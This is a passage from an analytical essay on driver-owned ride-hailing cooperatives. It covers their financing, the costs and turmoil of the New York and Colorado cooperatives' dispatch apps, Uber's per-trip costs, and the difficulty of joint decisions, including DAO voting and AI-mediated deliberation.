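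This problem seems fixable, as Ellerman (2020) argues in *On some alleged "problems" and alleged "solutions" in democratic firms*. A cooperative could, for instance, credit each member with a share of the money it invests and pay out that share when the member leaves, though it would then need cash whenever many members left at once.

Some evidence suggests that financing needs deter people from founding cooperatives. According to Dow, studies of 90 British manufacturing industries in the early 1980s found that higher capital requirements and greater risk discouraged new cooperatives more than new conventional firms. Belloc found a similar pattern in Italian manufacturing between 2003 and 2007.

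A ride-hailing app should then be one of the easier businesses for workers to start. At Belloc's prices, the platform costs $60,000 over its first year. If members paid $300 each, as they do in Colorado, 200 of them could buy it without borrowing. They would still be risking their savings, but only a modest amount. A lack of finance would explain the rarity of worker-owned platforms only if a competitive platform costs much more than this, or if founders can't find 200 people willing to pay.

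### Buying a platform instead of building one

Drivers could also buy an existing platform. Belloc finds that a buyout benefits them as long as i is below 100 per cent, whereas a start-up requires i to be zero.

In the buyout, the workers pay the owner only for the lost profit, Ii, which is $150 a quarter in the main example, and not for the $15,000 that the platform cost. Including interest, they pay $151.50. At that price, income per ride rises from about $11.18 to $18.67.

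An owner would be unlikely to agree to this. The company keeps $15,150 a quarter from its commissions after paying for monitoring, and a sensible owner would want at least that much to sell. If the workers borrowed $15,150 at an extra cost of 1 per cent, they would earn about $11.10 a ride, less than they made as the company's drivers. At a full price, any positive i makes a buyout a bad deal, as it does for a start-up. The easier condition applies mainly when investors have written off what they spent and want to sell.

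Belloc gives two other reasons why a buyout may be easier. Lenders probably take less risk on a business that is already running, and the workers already know the platform and each other. The second reason is much stronger for a plywood mill than for an app whose drivers have never met.

If buyouts are easier, their rarity is puzzling. Olsen (2013), in *The Relative Survival of Worker Cooperatives and Barriers to Their Creation*, argues that cooperatives are rare because people seldom form them, not because they perform badly. Founders lack money and credit, can earn more by keeping a good business for themselves, and have trouble organising a group. But converting an existing firm can overcome all these obstacles, so Olsen considers the explanation incomplete.

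Dow thinks cooperatives are hard to start partly because workers know less than founders about which platform ideas are valuable. Suppose half of all new ideas are worth $100,000 and the other half nothing, and only the founders know which are which. Workers would pay at most $50,000 for an idea, its average value. A founder with a good idea would make more by keeping it and hiring drivers, so only the worthless ideas would be for sale. This could prevent cooperatives from starting even if workers had plenty of money.

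The same difficulty affects buyouts, because employees can't trust what an owner tells them about the firm's prospects. They could investigate, but a driver who spends $500 on an accountant bears the whole cost and shares the benefit with everyone else. Dow supports subsidies for employees who buy their firms gradually. He doesn't think cheaper capital alone would produce many new cooperatives, and he favours federations of worker-owned firms to help create them.

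## What the software costs: The Drivers Cooperative in New York

Belloc's small app costs $60,000 in its first year, which a few hundred drivers could raise. The Drivers Cooperative, a driver-owned ride-hailing platform in New York, spent ten times as much on its app in 2022, and its drivers still couldn't rely on it. The cooperative's history is a good test of the third premise, that a cooperative can have the software on equal terms.

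### Starting with a rented app

The idea for the cooperative came out of classes at the Independent Drivers Guild, a drivers' organisation partly funded by Uber. Erik Forman, a labour organiser who taught there, recalls drivers asking him from his first day why they didn't start their own app. In 2019 he used a $25,000 grant to study worker ownership with about two dozen of them. Forman recounts in *Top Dead Center* (2022) that they calculated New Yorkers had spent about $5 billion on for-hire rides that year, and that Uber and Lyft had kept about $1.5 billion, or 30 per cent.

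Forman founded the cooperative with Ken Lewis, a driver, and Alissa Orlando, who had managed Uber's business in East Africa. Donations of about $25,000 and a repurposed grant paid for a rudimentary off-the-shelf app. Congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez became the first customer in 2020, when she and two other politicians hired the cooperative to take Bronx voters to the polls. Lenders, mostly from the cooperative movement, then provided $300,000 in loans, so the drivers kept full ownership.

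The founders had wanted their own software for the public launch in May 2021, but it was late, so they used a ready-made app from a New York software company. Within two months more than 40,000 people had downloaded it and over 4,000 drivers had signed up.

Forman drew much the same lesson from this as Konczal had from Uber. In March 2022, before the worst of the trouble with the app, he wrote that a newcomer with little capital could "rent or buy the resources that larger incumbents have spent billions to develop", especially software.

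The cooperative's prices left little money after it paid its drivers. Aspen Institute's *Erik Forman, Co-Founder, The Drivers Cooperative* quotes Forman as saying that customers paid 5 per cent less than on Uber while drivers earned 30 per cent more. Suppose Uber charges $20 for a ride and keeps 30 per cent, as in the drivers' estimate, and its driver gets $14. The cooperative would charge $19 and pay its driver $18.20, leaving 80 cents for software, staff and everything else. If Uber kept 40 per cent, the cooperative would have $3.40 left for those costs. If Uber kept only 25 per cent, the cooperative would lose 50 cents a ride before covering any of them.

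### The app and the cooperative come apart

Stefano Tortorici, an Italian researcher, arrived in New York in April 2024 to study the cooperative and tried to book one of its cars from the airport. The app didn't work because the cooperative had stopped paying for the Google services the app ran on.

*The Blown Head Gasket Effect* (Tortorici, 2026) draws on 16 interviews, three months of fieldwork, and the cooperative's documents and internal messages. Tortorici interviewed drivers, managers, board members and one technical expert, but lists no one as a software engineer, so the engineers' views are probably underrepresented. The cooperative was also in crisis at the time, which made people hesitant to talk.

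In 2022, drivers completed 165,000 trips, revenue grew twelvefold to $6.1 million, and a crowdfunding campaign raised $1.6 million. The cooperative wanted a large share of the city's paratransit work, the rides for disabled passengers that the transit agency pays for. Paratransit amounted to more than 30,000 rides a day and paid better than ordinary ride-hailing.

The Drivers Cooperative also spent $600,000 on its platform that year, mostly from grants. Its undated notice *Help Beta-test driver-owned rideshare in New York City!* describes the resulting app, CO-OP 2.0, as the cooperative's first fully custom-built one. CO-OP 2.0 was still only planned in the cooperative's 2023 documents, so passengers probably booked most of the 2022 trips through bought-in software.

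Forman later said that building an app as good as Uber's was much harder than the founders had expected. The software has to track every car, match riders and drivers continuously, plan routes, and still be simple enough for passengers to use without thinking. The cooperative's version had bugs that made drivers lose rides. It couldn't handle shared trips, and it had no way to prove that a driver had completed a job, so the brokers who supplied its paratransit work could withhold payment. That last fault was especially damaging because the cooperative was relying on paratransit to grow.

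A driver wrote in an internal chat that engineering and maintenance cost nearly $50,000 a month by December 2023. The cooperative's revenue after paying drivers was about the same, so nothing was left for dispatchers, finance or support. The driver warned that "if this keeps up, we won't have a co-op".

Fifty thousand dollars a month pays for only a small engineering team in New York. Tortorici puts a reasonably priced engineer at $150 to $200 an hour, so the money would have covered 250 to 333 hours, or about two full-time engineers, with nothing left for servers or maps. But the price looked high to drivers, who earned roughly $20 to $40 an hour. A driver making $30 would have had to work almost six hours to pay for one hour of an engineer's time at $175. One driver told Tortorici that the developers had charged above the market rate, and another called the platform "the biggest mistake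 that we have made".

Nine members of the operations and platform team signed a resignation letter in June 2022, and a second letter followed in May 2023. Forman left the board that October. He and some of the engineers kept improving the app through a new technology company, while the cooperative in New York did without it. Tortorici compares the split to a blown head gasket, the seal between a car's engine block and cylinder head. The gasket stands for the trust that had joined the drivers to the engineers.

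In the summer of 2024 the cooperative had three overworked full-time staff and some volunteers. It had publicized recruiting 12,000 drivers, but fewer than 50 were driving full-time and about 50 more part-time. Revenue was down by about 60 per cent from 2022. The remaining drivers depended on subcontracted paratransit trips, which they received through another company's dispatch software, and they often waited a long time to be paid.

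Tortorici's interviewees blamed poorly drafted bylaws, power struggles and a lack of transparency as well as the app. The split between drivers and engineers had as much to do with how members with different interests make decisions as with technology. But when Tortorici asked about the biggest problem, most members named the platform. The cooperative's finances support that answer, since a business that spends on software all the revenue left after paying drivers can't last without grants.

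Members elected a new board in September 2024. A year later the cooperative had reconnected with its app and still hoped to offer rides to the general public. It isn't clear how much business it has won back since then.

### The cost per ride

After fixing many of the bugs, Forman's group offered the New York app to drivers elsewhere, and Drivers Cooperative Colorado launched it with blue branding in 2024. This spared the Colorado cooperative most of the cost of writing an app, but it still had to pay to run one. *Drive Change*, its fundraising appeal that ended in March 2025, listed that expense as $8,500 a month. The appeal raised $6,547 in total.

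The software still didn't work well. Westword's *Driver-Owned Rideshare App Fixing Bugs, Relaunching This Summer* quotes a driver, Shawn Strain, who was about eight miles from a passenger but got no notification because the app had sent the ride to someone about 47 miles away. Having more drivers nearby doesn't help if the app fails to notify them.

The table compares what each platform spent on technology per ride. Uber's figures come from its annual report for 2024 and include food deliveries as well as rides.

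| Platform | Spending on technology | Rides | Cost per ride |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York cooperative, 2022 | $600,000 a year | 165,000 a year | $3.64 |
| Colorado cooperative, first app | $8,500 a month | about 1,500 a month | $5.67 |
| Colorado cooperative, TADA's app | flat fee per ride | about 2,000 a month | $0.60 |
| Uber, 2024 | $3.1 billion a year | 11.3 billion a year | $0.28 |

The two figures cover somewhat different costs. Uber's is its research and development budget, which covers many products besides dispatch but leaves out most of the cost of its data centres. The New York figure includes building an app as well as running one. But the gap is too wide for these differences to explain. Uber spent about 5,000 times as much as the New York cooperative but had about 68,000 times as many trips. With the same spending, the cooperative would have needed almost 2.2 million trips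 a year, or 6,000 a day, to get its cost down to 28 cents a ride.

This is much more a problem of scale than of finance. Belloc's extra cost of capital would hardly have mattered in New York. If the cooperative had borrowed the whole $600,000 at ten percentage points more than an investor would have paid, it would have paid an extra 36 cents a trip in interest, a tenth of the cost of the software.

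### Renting from a company that becomes a rival

The Colorado cooperative solved the problem by switching in July 2025 to software rented from TADA, a Singapore company. TADA charges about 60 cents a ride, with no other technology fee. At 2,000 rides a month, that is $1,200, compared with $8,500 for the old app. The bill now also falls when the cooperative provides fewer rides.

TADA can afford this because it has already built its app for other countries, where it has handled more than 150 million trips. Its chief executive, Sean Kim, told Westword that matching a driver with a passenger takes the same work for a $100 trip as for a $10 one, so he sees no reason to take $20 of the larger fare. Elsewhere, TADA charges drivers a flat fee of around 78 to 92 cents, according to Fortune's *The world's leading blockchain-based taxi app is setting its sights on New York City* (2025). Drivers can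 now use a tested ride-hailing app for less than a dollar a ride, so on price alone the third premise looks fairly sound.

The cooperative looks weaker on control. Because TADA owns the app, members can vote to change the commission but can't change how the software picks a driver unless TADA agrees. Switching suppliers is also hard. The cooperative's service was down for about eleven weeks when it moved to TADA.

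TADA, the cooperative's software supplier, now has its own service in New York, the cooperative's home city. In March it announced that it would launch there, and said that its partnership with the Denver drivers had let it test its platform against American standards (TADA, 2026). According to The Rideshare Guy's *Weekly Roundup*, the New York app is called Throo and charges drivers about $1 or less per ride. Throo is also the company that opened in Denver in September.

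It isn't clear whether the cooperative and Throo will compete for drivers or work together. If they compete, the cooperative is in a difficult position, because its driver keeps $24 of a $30 fare, while a Throo driver would keep about $29 if the fee is similar to New York's. The cooperative's members share any profit and elect the board, but a driver may well prefer the extra $5. A dollar a ride may not cover Throo's other costs for long.

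### Where Uber's commission goes

Uber's revenue was about $3.90 per trip in 2024. This is roughly its commission, but the figure includes whole fares in some places, such as Britain, where Uber legally provides the ride and counts the driver's pay as a cost. It also includes revenue from Uber's freight business, most of which goes to trucking companies.

| Where the money went | Billions of dollars | Per trip | Share of revenue |
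|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance, card fees, data centres, and drivers and truckers Uber pays directly | 26.7 | $2.36 | 61% |
| Sales and marketing | 4.3 | $0.38 | 10% |
| General and administrative | 3.6 | $0.32 | 8% |
| Research and development | 3.1 | $0.28 | 7% |
| Operations and support | 2.7 | $0.24 | 6% |
| Depreciation and amortisation | 0.7 | $0.06 | 2% |
| Operating profit | 2.8 | $0.25 | 6% |

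Operations and support is the closest of these to ordinary management overhead. It costs 24 cents a trip and covers the people who run Uber's business in each city, deal with drivers and answer complaints. Research and development pays for the software that handles the rest of the supervision, among much else. General and administrative costs include executives, lawyers and accountants. Counting all of these as management gives 84 cents a trip, which is surely too much, so the true figure is between 24 and 84 cents.

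Customers paid about $14 for the average trip. A cooperative that matched Uber's other costs and spent nothing on management could raise drivers' pay or cut fares by at most 6 per cent of that price. If it also gave up the profit Uber makes, it would have another 25 cents per trip. These amounts would be useful to a driver, but a few extra minutes between rides would cancel them out.

Konczal was right that the app isn't Uber's major cost. He seems to have been wrong about marketing, which he saw mainly as a cost of entering a new market. Fifteen years after it launched, Uber was still spending more on sales and marketing than on research and development. Some of that spending defends its position against rivals, and a cooperative that wants Uber's passengers would presumably have to spend some money on marketing too.

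### If AI writes the code

AI coding tools can now do much of the programming that the New York cooperative paid engineers to do in 2022. Cheaper code should help a small platform more than a large one, even if both save the same proportion. If the tools cut software spending by 80 per cent everywhere, the New York cooperative's cost would fall from $3.64 a ride to 73 cents, and Uber's from 28 cents to about 6. The cooperative would still pay 13 times as much per ride, but drivers' pay depends on the dollar difference, which would shrink from $3.36 to 67 cents.

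No drivers' cooperative seems to have shown yet that it can replace its app this way. The ownerless ride-matching app that Social.Wiki describes works, but its makers have used it for only one ride so far, so something other than the code is limiting its use.

The two American cooperatives also suggest what costs would remain if code were free. New York already had its app's code when the app went offline in 2024 over an unpaid bill for Google services. Colorado got most of its first app ready-made and still paid $8,500 a month. Part of that was probably for engineers' time, which AI tools could reduce by fixing bugs and updating the app when Apple or Google changes its phone software. But a map provider charges for its maps however the app was written, and someone has to take responsibility when the service fails on a Saturday night.

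The Colorado cooperative also has costs unrelated to software. Its annual permit costs $16,000, or 67 cents a ride at Denverite's figure of 2,000 rides a month, which is slightly more than TADA's app. The permit would have cost $4.64 a ride if the cooperative hadn't lobbied the legislature to reduce the fee. That reduction saved it about $4 a ride, about as much as switching to TADA did.

If the cooperative's average fare is $30, its 20 per cent commission brings in $6. The permit takes 67 cents of that, TADA takes 60 cents, and card processing, at a common American rate of 2.9 per cent plus 30 cents, takes $1.17. That leaves $3.56 a ride, or about $7,100 a month, for insurance, marketing, support and staff. Free software would add $1,200 a month. The old app, at $8,500 a month, would have left nothing. AI-written code could therefore have made a great difference to a cooperative building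 its own app, but it makes only a small difference to one that already rents.

New York requires a ride-hailing platform to register a "base" from which it dispatches cars, pay a $1,500 application fee and insure its vehicles, according to WNYC's *New ride-hailing app openly breaks NYC regulations*. The app, Empower, lets drivers set their own fares and keep all of the money, and it has been operating without a base. Part of its price advantage may come from avoiding costs that a law-abiding cooperative has to pay.

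Cheap software also benefits a cooperative's rivals, such as Empower and Throo. If almost anyone can put together a dispatch app, a cooperative will face more rivals that charge drivers little or nothing, and its low commission will be less attractive. This could be very good for drivers without leading to more worker ownership. Uber will use the same tools, and The Rideshare Guy already reports AI-driven job cuts there.

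### Sharing one protocol

Small platforms could also share the cost of software. *Envisioning Alternative Futures for Delivery Work* (Liu, Nagaraj Rao and colleagues, 2026) proposes OpenCourier, a protocol for delivery couriers. A protocol is a common set of rules for how programs exchange information. Email uses one, which is why Gmail users can write to Outlook users.

Local delivery platforms in the United States mostly license their software from two vendors, which can be expensive and leaves the platforms little room to adapt it. Each platform also has to find customers on its own. Under OpenCourier, platforms would stay independent but describe couriers, orders and payments in the same format, so a program written for one would work for the others. A developer who found a better way to combine orders at dinner time could publish it for every platform on the network to use.

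A restaurant would search a shared directory, perhaps kept by a union or city government, for platforms that deliver in its area. It would send one of them the order's pickup address, destination, deadline and pay in the standard format. The platform would offer the job to a courier through any compatible app, taking into account any preferences the courier had entered, such as a weight limit. Couriers could belong to several platforms and take their delivery history with them when they moved. The protocol could also enforce a few rules, for instance by rejecting a platform's request to remove a courier if the reason field were empty.

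Cooperatives could save a lot by sharing an app. If a good app costs $50,000 a month to maintain, as New York's did, a single cooperative with 2,000 rides a month would pay $25 a ride. Twenty-five cooperatives of that size sharing the app would pay $1 a ride, plus their own bills for maps and support. CoopCycle, a federation of bicycle courier cooperatives, already shares software among its members.

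But OpenCourier is still a blueprint. Existing platforms would have to change their systems or connect them through a translation program, and customers would have to start using it too. Nobody has settled who would keep dishonest platforms out of the directory, or what would happen if two platforms in the same city undercut each other on pay. Someone would also have to pay for maintenance, and each platform would rather leave that to the others.

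Drivers have already tried something similar on a small scale. After the split in New York, Forman's group ran the app as a shared resource for cooperatives in several cities until at least April 2025, when the Colorado cooperative stopped using it.

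## Deciding together: the cost that dispatch software leaves in place

Cooperatives in several cities could run the same app, but the members of each still had to settle the fares, the commission and the rule for choosing a driver. Members may disagree about all of these. The fourth premise is that cooperatives have no other handicap large enough to matter, but the difficulty of settling such disagreements may be one.

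### The cheapest owner

In *Ownership and Organizational Form*, Hansmann (2006) asks which of the groups that deal with a firm should own it. Investors, workers, suppliers and customers can each either own the firm or protect themselves by contract. Contracts work badly when people have nobody else to deal with, when the firm can change the terms after they have committed themselves, or when it knows things that they don't. Ownership also has costs, such as bearing risk, keeping an eye on managers and making decisions jointly. The theory is that ownership tends to go to whichever group makes the total lowest:

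total cost if group j owns the firm = O_j + Σ_i K_ij

O_j is group j's cost of owning the firm, and K_ij is the cost of contracting with group i when group j owns it.

Suppose investors own a ride-hailing platform. Ownership costs them 20 cents a ride, and disputes with drivers and drivers' precautions against sudden rule changes cost another 90 cents. If drivers own the platform instead, those 90 cents disappear, but lenders' precautions cost 30 cents. Driver ownership is then cheaper as long as owning the platform costs the drivers less than 80 cents a ride. Better dispatch software saves the same amount under either owner, so it doesn't change that limit. Multi-homing lowers the limit, because a driver who can switch apps in seconds needs less protection. If the 90 cents fell to 40, the limit would fall to 30 cents.

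Hansmann thinks the cost of joint decisions matters a lot in this comparison. Owners spend time learning about the issues, arguing and forming coalitions. They may then choose badly, because a majority vote follows the median owner's preference and can ignore a minority with much more at stake, or because a few well-informed members control the agenda.

His evidence is that when a firm has many owners, they nearly always want much the same thing. Farmers' marketing cooperatives typically handle a single crop, although handling several would spread the risk. Employee-owned firms usually belong to one kind of worker, such as the drivers in a bus company or the senior lawyers in a law firm. Some law firms used to divide profits strictly by age, which removed any financial reward for working harder but left the partners with less to argue about.

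Hansmann himself calls this evidence casual, and he isn't sure whether the time spent deciding or the bad decisions do more harm. He also assumes that inefficient kinds of ownership eventually lose out, which is doubtful if workers can't raise the money to buy a firm. But a shortage of money wouldn't explain why the members of existing worker-owned firms are so alike. Mondragon, whose members include managers as well as factory workers, is a large exception.

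Franchises are a more worrying comparison for ride-hailing. Local shopkeepers often jointly own the company behind their hardware or grocery brand, but fast-food franchisees rarely do. Hansmann suggests that a fast-food chain has to punish or expel outlets that let standards slip, and that co-owners find it hard to treat one another so harshly. A drivers' cooperative also has to remove dangerous drivers before they ruin its reputation. The plywood mills did expel shirkers, but their members could see who was shirking.

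### Drivers who want different things

Although drivers for an app all do the same job, their hours vary more than those of a bus company's drivers, which makes them less than ideal as joint owners. Some drive 60 hours a week and others only on Friday nights.

Suppose a cooperative of 100 drivers has to raise $17,200 a month. Forty drive full time and provide 400 rides each, and sixty drive occasionally and provide 20 each, for a total of 17,200 rides. The cooperative could charge each driver $1 a ride or a flat $172 a month. With the per-ride fee, an occasional driver would pay $20 a month and a full-time driver would pay $400. If each driver has one vote and chooses the lower fee, the per-ride fee wins by 60 to 40. The full-time drivers, who provide 93 per cent of the rides, could then each save $228 a month by moving to a rival that charges the flat fee. If they all left, the cooperative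 would collect only $1,200 a month.

Farm cooperatives often give members votes in proportion to the crops they supply. If the drivers voted in proportion to their rides, the flat fee would win easily, and it would work out to $8.60 a ride for an occasional driver. The occasional drivers would presumably leave, and the cooperative would lose their cars at the busiest times. A fee per ride with a monthly cap is a possible compromise, but somebody has to propose it and persuade both sides.

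Drivers also disagree depending on where they work. Those who wait at the airport usually want rides to go to whoever has waited longest, while those who work in the city centre prefer rides to go to the nearest car. If a cooperative spends money on airport access, as Colorado's did, drivers who never go there help pay for it.

Drivers have less in common with engineers than with one another. Engineers want good salaries and time to do the work properly, and the drivers' fares have to fund both. This conflict helped divide the New York cooperative. Hansmann's theory implies that hiring engineers would be safer than making them members. The drivers would then have to judge work they may not understand, though they would have the same problem if the engineers were members.

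Some evidence from Italy suggests that differences like these weaken cooperatives. In *Gigs of their Own*, Bunders (2024) surveyed 425 members of four connected platform cooperatives for freelancers such as stage technicians, coaches and programmers. Members felt less committed the further they thought the cooperative's priorities were from their own, by 0.46 points on a five-point scale for each extra point of difference. Gaps over pay, security and career prospects mattered about twice as much as gaps over friendships, prestige or interesting work. Members who knew more people in the cooperative were more committed, but the gaps mattered no less for them. Because the survey was done only once, it can't show that disagreement caused the lower commitment.

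### Nearest driver or longest wait

Dispatch software needs a goal, and members may disagree about that goal even if they all want the software to be fair. Suppose Maya is idle in the city centre and Leo, who has waited longer, is idle in a suburb eight minutes away. Passengers in the centre request rides at 9:00, 9:20 and 9:40. Each ride costs $12, takes ten minutes and ends in the centre, two minutes from the next passenger.

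If the software sends the nearest driver, Maya gets all three rides. If it sends whoever has been idle longest, Leo drives in from the suburb for the first ride, Maya takes the second and Leo, who is now in the centre, takes the third.

| Rule | Passengers' total wait | Maya's fares | Leo's fares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest driver | 6 minutes | $36 | $0 |
| Longest-waiting driver | 12 minutes | $12 | $24 |

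The members could instead have the software minimise W + λG, where W is the passengers' total wait in minutes and G is the gap in dollars between the two drivers' fares. λ is the number of extra minutes of waiting that the members would accept to narrow the gap by a dollar. The nearest-driver rule scores 6 + 36λ and the longest-wait rule scores 12 + 12λ, so the longest-wait rule is better if λ is above 0.25. Software can find the best assignment for any λ, but the members can't settle λ by calculation. Maya would vote for zero and Leo for something above 0.25. The passengers don't have a vote, although they can switch to Uber.

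As a compromise, the cooperative could send the longest-waiting driver unless that driver is much further away than the nearest one, but members would have the same argument about where to set the limit. Leo is six minutes further away than Maya, so a five-minute limit gives Maya all three rides, while a seven-minute limit gives Leo two. Uber also has to choose a rule, but nearly all its shareholders want the one that makes the most money.

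In 2019 Min Kyung Lee and colleagues described WeBuildAI, a method for involving people in choosing such rules, which they tested at a service that takes donated food to charities. Donors, volunteers, charities and staff each built a computer model of their own views, for example by choosing between pairs of possible recipients. For each new donation, the models ranked the charities, and the system combined the rankings as votes on where the food should go. The researchers found that this improved the fairness of the process and the distribution of the food. People also did not have to debate every delivery. But somebody still had to decide how much weight to give each group's models, the same kind of question that divides full-time and occasional drivers.

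Cooperatives' own organisations are confident that worker ownership helps. CECOP, a European federation of cooperatives, argues that workers must have a say in developing data tools and that worker-owned platforms are a good guarantee of this. The Platform Cooperativism Consortium's *Cooperatives at the Intersection of Fair Algorithmic Design* says that cooperatives may use algorithms that distribute tasks fairly, and praises AppJusto, a Brazilian platform, for publishing its code. Publishing the code would let Leo see why he got no rides, but it wouldn't settle whether he should have had some. *Democratic Innovation in Mondragon* (Frey, Gnisa and Lopez, 2026) describes how Mondragon's cooperatives try to balance democracy with economic efficiency when they develop new technology, so even experienced cooperatives have to work at this balance.

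Members can't always choose the rule, either. For *Platform cooperatives and the dilemmas of platform worker-member participation*, Mannan and Pek (2023) interviewed a founder or senior leader at each of 21 platform cooperatives. Seven of the cooperatives used software from an outside organisation, which sometimes kept the final say over changes. Colorado's arrangement with TADA may at least spare its drivers some arguments about dispatch.

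### How many members take part

In 1911 the sociologist Robert Michels argued that democratic organisations end up under the control of a small elite, which he called the "iron law of oligarchy". In *Silicon law of oligarchy*, Bunders (2023) used 418 of the responses to his Italian survey to test whether online tools prevent this. The cooperatives hold their general assemblies by video and often poll members online, so taking part should be fairly easy.

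Only 19.1 per cent of the respondents said they took part in any decision or that the cooperative took their opinion into account. The figure was 15.3 per cent for strategic decisions and 7.7 per cent for day-to-day ones. The true figures for all 8,521 members of the four cooperatives are probably lower, since Bunders thinks people who answer surveys are also more likely to take part in decisions. But many of those members had done no recent work through the cooperatives and perhaps had little reason to vote.

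The estimated chance of taking part rose with commitment, from 2 per cent for the least committed members to 50 per cent for the most committed. It also rose with useful contacts in the cooperative, from about 10 per cent for members with none to 33 per cent for those with the most. Education, digital skills and the size of the cooperative had no detectable effect. The result for size is weak evidence because there were only four cooperatives and the smallest provided ten responses.

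Some of Mannan and Pek's interviewees reported similar numbers. At a stock-photography cooperative with about 1,900 members, just under 20 per cent had voted in the latest ballot, which was still twice the quorum. A ride-hailing founder said general assemblies were difficult because the service needed drivers on the road day and night. The founder of a delivery cooperative wanted a full-time employee to work on member participation but couldn't afford one. Online meetings helped in some places. Members of a cleaning cooperative listened through headphones while they worked and stopped to comment. But some waste pickers in another organisation didn't have enough memory on their phones for the app.

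Mannan and Pek found that members who also work for other platforms, a practice called multi-homing, may have less time and less reason to take part in decisions. One media cooperative closed some of its discussion channels to members because they also worked for competitors.

Meetings also cost more per ride when members drive less. A two-hour quarterly meeting takes 12 seconds per ride from a full-time driver who provides 600 rides a quarter. Colorado's roughly 1,200 drivers average about five rides a quarter each, so the same meeting would take 24 minutes per ride. If drivers' time is worth $25 an hour, the meeting costs the full-time driver 8 cents a ride and the average Colorado driver $10. If all members attend, the cost per ride depends on the average number of rides per member, regardless of how many members there are.

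Most of Colorado's drivers wouldn't attend meetings. They could elect a board, let it hire a manager and ignore the details, as small shareholders in large companies do. That would take little of their time, and low turnout does little harm if the voters want roughly what the other drivers want, but it does more when the vote is about the dispatch rule and the regulars at meetings are mostly airport drivers.

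### Votes written into code

Decentralised autonomous organisations, or DAOs, have automated governance further than any cooperative has. A DAO keeps its rules and often its money in programs on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain together. People who hold its tokens can vote on proposals or delegate their votes. If a proposal passes, the program can make the payment or change the code without a manager.

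This hasn't persuaded most people to vote. *Systematizing DAO Governance* (Madhwal, Lebedev and colleagues, 2026) found that median turnout across 54 DAOs was about 4.3 per cent of all tokens. The largest delegate typically held about 42 per cent of delegated votes, and the ten largest held 98 per cent. In 24 of the 38 DAOs with a workable quorum, one delegate could meet it alone, although winning the vote might still require others. In another eleven DAOs, the quorum was larger than all delegated votes combined, so nothing could pass until holders delegated more votes.

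Some of this concentration reflects wealth, since token holders, unlike members of a worker cooperative, can buy extra votes, but the rules also contribute. Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2026), in *On the Centralization of Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations*, examined 48 large DAOs and found that measures meant to improve security or turnout also concentrated power. Thirty-six required holders to register their tokens before voting, and in 32 of those, holders had registered less than half of the eligible tokens. *Fairness in Token Delegation* (2025) concludes that delegation, which is meant to help people who don't have time to vote, often worsens inequality and gives votes to delegates who don't share the holder's interests. A cooperative with one vote per member could have the same problems if most drivers delegated their votes to a few well-known colleagues.

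Whoever writes the proposal may also have an advantage. *Voting Biases in Decentralized Autonomous Organization (DAO) Governance* (2026) finds that how people vote is associated with an option's position on the ballot and the stance it takes. Many DAOs also have guardians or security councils that can stop a dangerous decision, so they still rely on people's judgement in an emergency. Automatic vote counting saves some administrative work, but token holders still have to read the proposals and decide what they think, and most don't seem to find that worthwhile.

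### What AI could save

AI might reduce the time members spend deciding together. Much recent work builds on the Habermas Machine, an AI mediator that Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues introduced in 2024. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) explains that one language model drafts statements a group might agree on, and another predicts how strongly each participant would support them. Participants criticise a draft, and the system revises it. More than 56 per cent of participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators.

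Groups were also less divided afterwards, according to *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026). The first statements gave majority and minority views roughly proportionate weight, but the revised ones tended to give the minority too much. Current models are much more capable than those in the experiment, so they can presumably write better statements. But the participants were discussing public issues, and a driver may be less willing to compromise on a rule that would cost him $24 before ten o'clock.

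*Habermolt* (2026) notes that systems like this save time for the mediator but not for the participants, who still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops. It explores AI representatives that would deliberate on people's behalf. A cooperative could also just use AI to summarise proposals. If ten minutes with a good summary replaced the two-hour meeting, the time spent per ride would fall to one second for the full-time driver and two minutes, worth about 83 cents, for the average Colorado driver. That would be a large saving, but 83 cents is still more than the cooperative pays TADA for its app.

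An AI representative could cut the time a member spends on decisions almost to zero, much as the models in WeBuildAI did. It would have to predict what the member wanted, including on matters the member had never considered. If most members kept the default settings, whoever chose those settings would have much the same power as a DAO's largest delegate. No drivers' cooperative seems to have tried this, so it is hard to say how serious the problem would be.

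None of these tools gives Maya and Leo the same interests. They reduce the time a decision takes, which is only one of Hansmann's two costs. They might also improve decisions by finding a compromise nobody had noticed or by replaying last month's rides under each dispatch rule. But a replay would show each driver exactly how much he or she stood to lose, which could make agreement harder. Optimising for consensus may also conflict with the purpose of deliberation, which is to let people reason together freely, according to an argument by Volpe cited in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*.

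### What members gain from a vote

Time spent on decisions can also bring benefits, because members may know things that managers don't. Mannan and Pek's interviewees said that participation improved decisions, developed members' skills and brought in people whom others usually ignored. In one waste-collection organisation, workers' demands in WhatsApp groups went to the staff's weekly meeting and led to changes. Leaders of cooperatives have some reason to speak well of participation, but even a small benefit can justify the time. If a two-hour meeting saves a full-time driver more than 12 seconds per ride over the next quarter, the driver gets back more time than the meeting took.

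Voting can also reveal preferences that a market misses. *the ownership of firms* (2018) summarises an argument from Hansmann's 1996 book that a firm dealing with people by contract tries to satisfy those who are about to leave. A vote, on this argument, follows the median member, who is probably closer to the average. Suppose accident insurance costs 10 cents a ride and is worth 30 cents to a typical driver but only 2 cents to one who is thinking of quitting. A company that wants to keep the second driver would do better to raise pay by 10 cents a ride. A cooperative made up mostly of typical drivers would vote for the insurance, which would leave each typical driver 20 cents a ride better off than with the raise.

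Evidence from older cooperatives is encouraging. Young-Hyman (2026), in *From Tradeoff to Advantage*, concludes from large-scale data on French worker cooperatives that democratic governance can raise productivity and reduce inequality under the right conditions. He recommends it particularly for knowledge-intensive organisations, but for drivers, ride-hailing platforms mostly aren't knowledge-intensive. Billiet et al. (2023), in *Exit, Voice, or Both*, argue that involving the people who depend on an organisation makes it more resilient and protects them in a crisis. This fits the plywood mills, where members accepted pay cuts that kept nearly everyone in work. The cuts may have been easier to accept because members could vote out the board that proposed them.

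A ride-hailing cooperative could try to get these benefits at a lower cost by giving votes only to people who drive a lot. Bunders suggests stricter membership criteria, or a federation of small cooperatives whose members have similar interests. Full-time drivers would probably agree more often, and meetings would cost them only a few cents a ride. But occasional drivers, who shorten pickup times on Friday nights, would have no more say than they have at Uber.

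## Which worker-owned platforms have lasted

A cooperative can survive low turnout, disagreements, a small fleet or an unreliable app. The New York and Colorado cooperatives had most of these problems and were still operating when researchers and reporters last checked. But two cases are too few to show how often worker-owned platforms last, or which kinds do.

### How many there are

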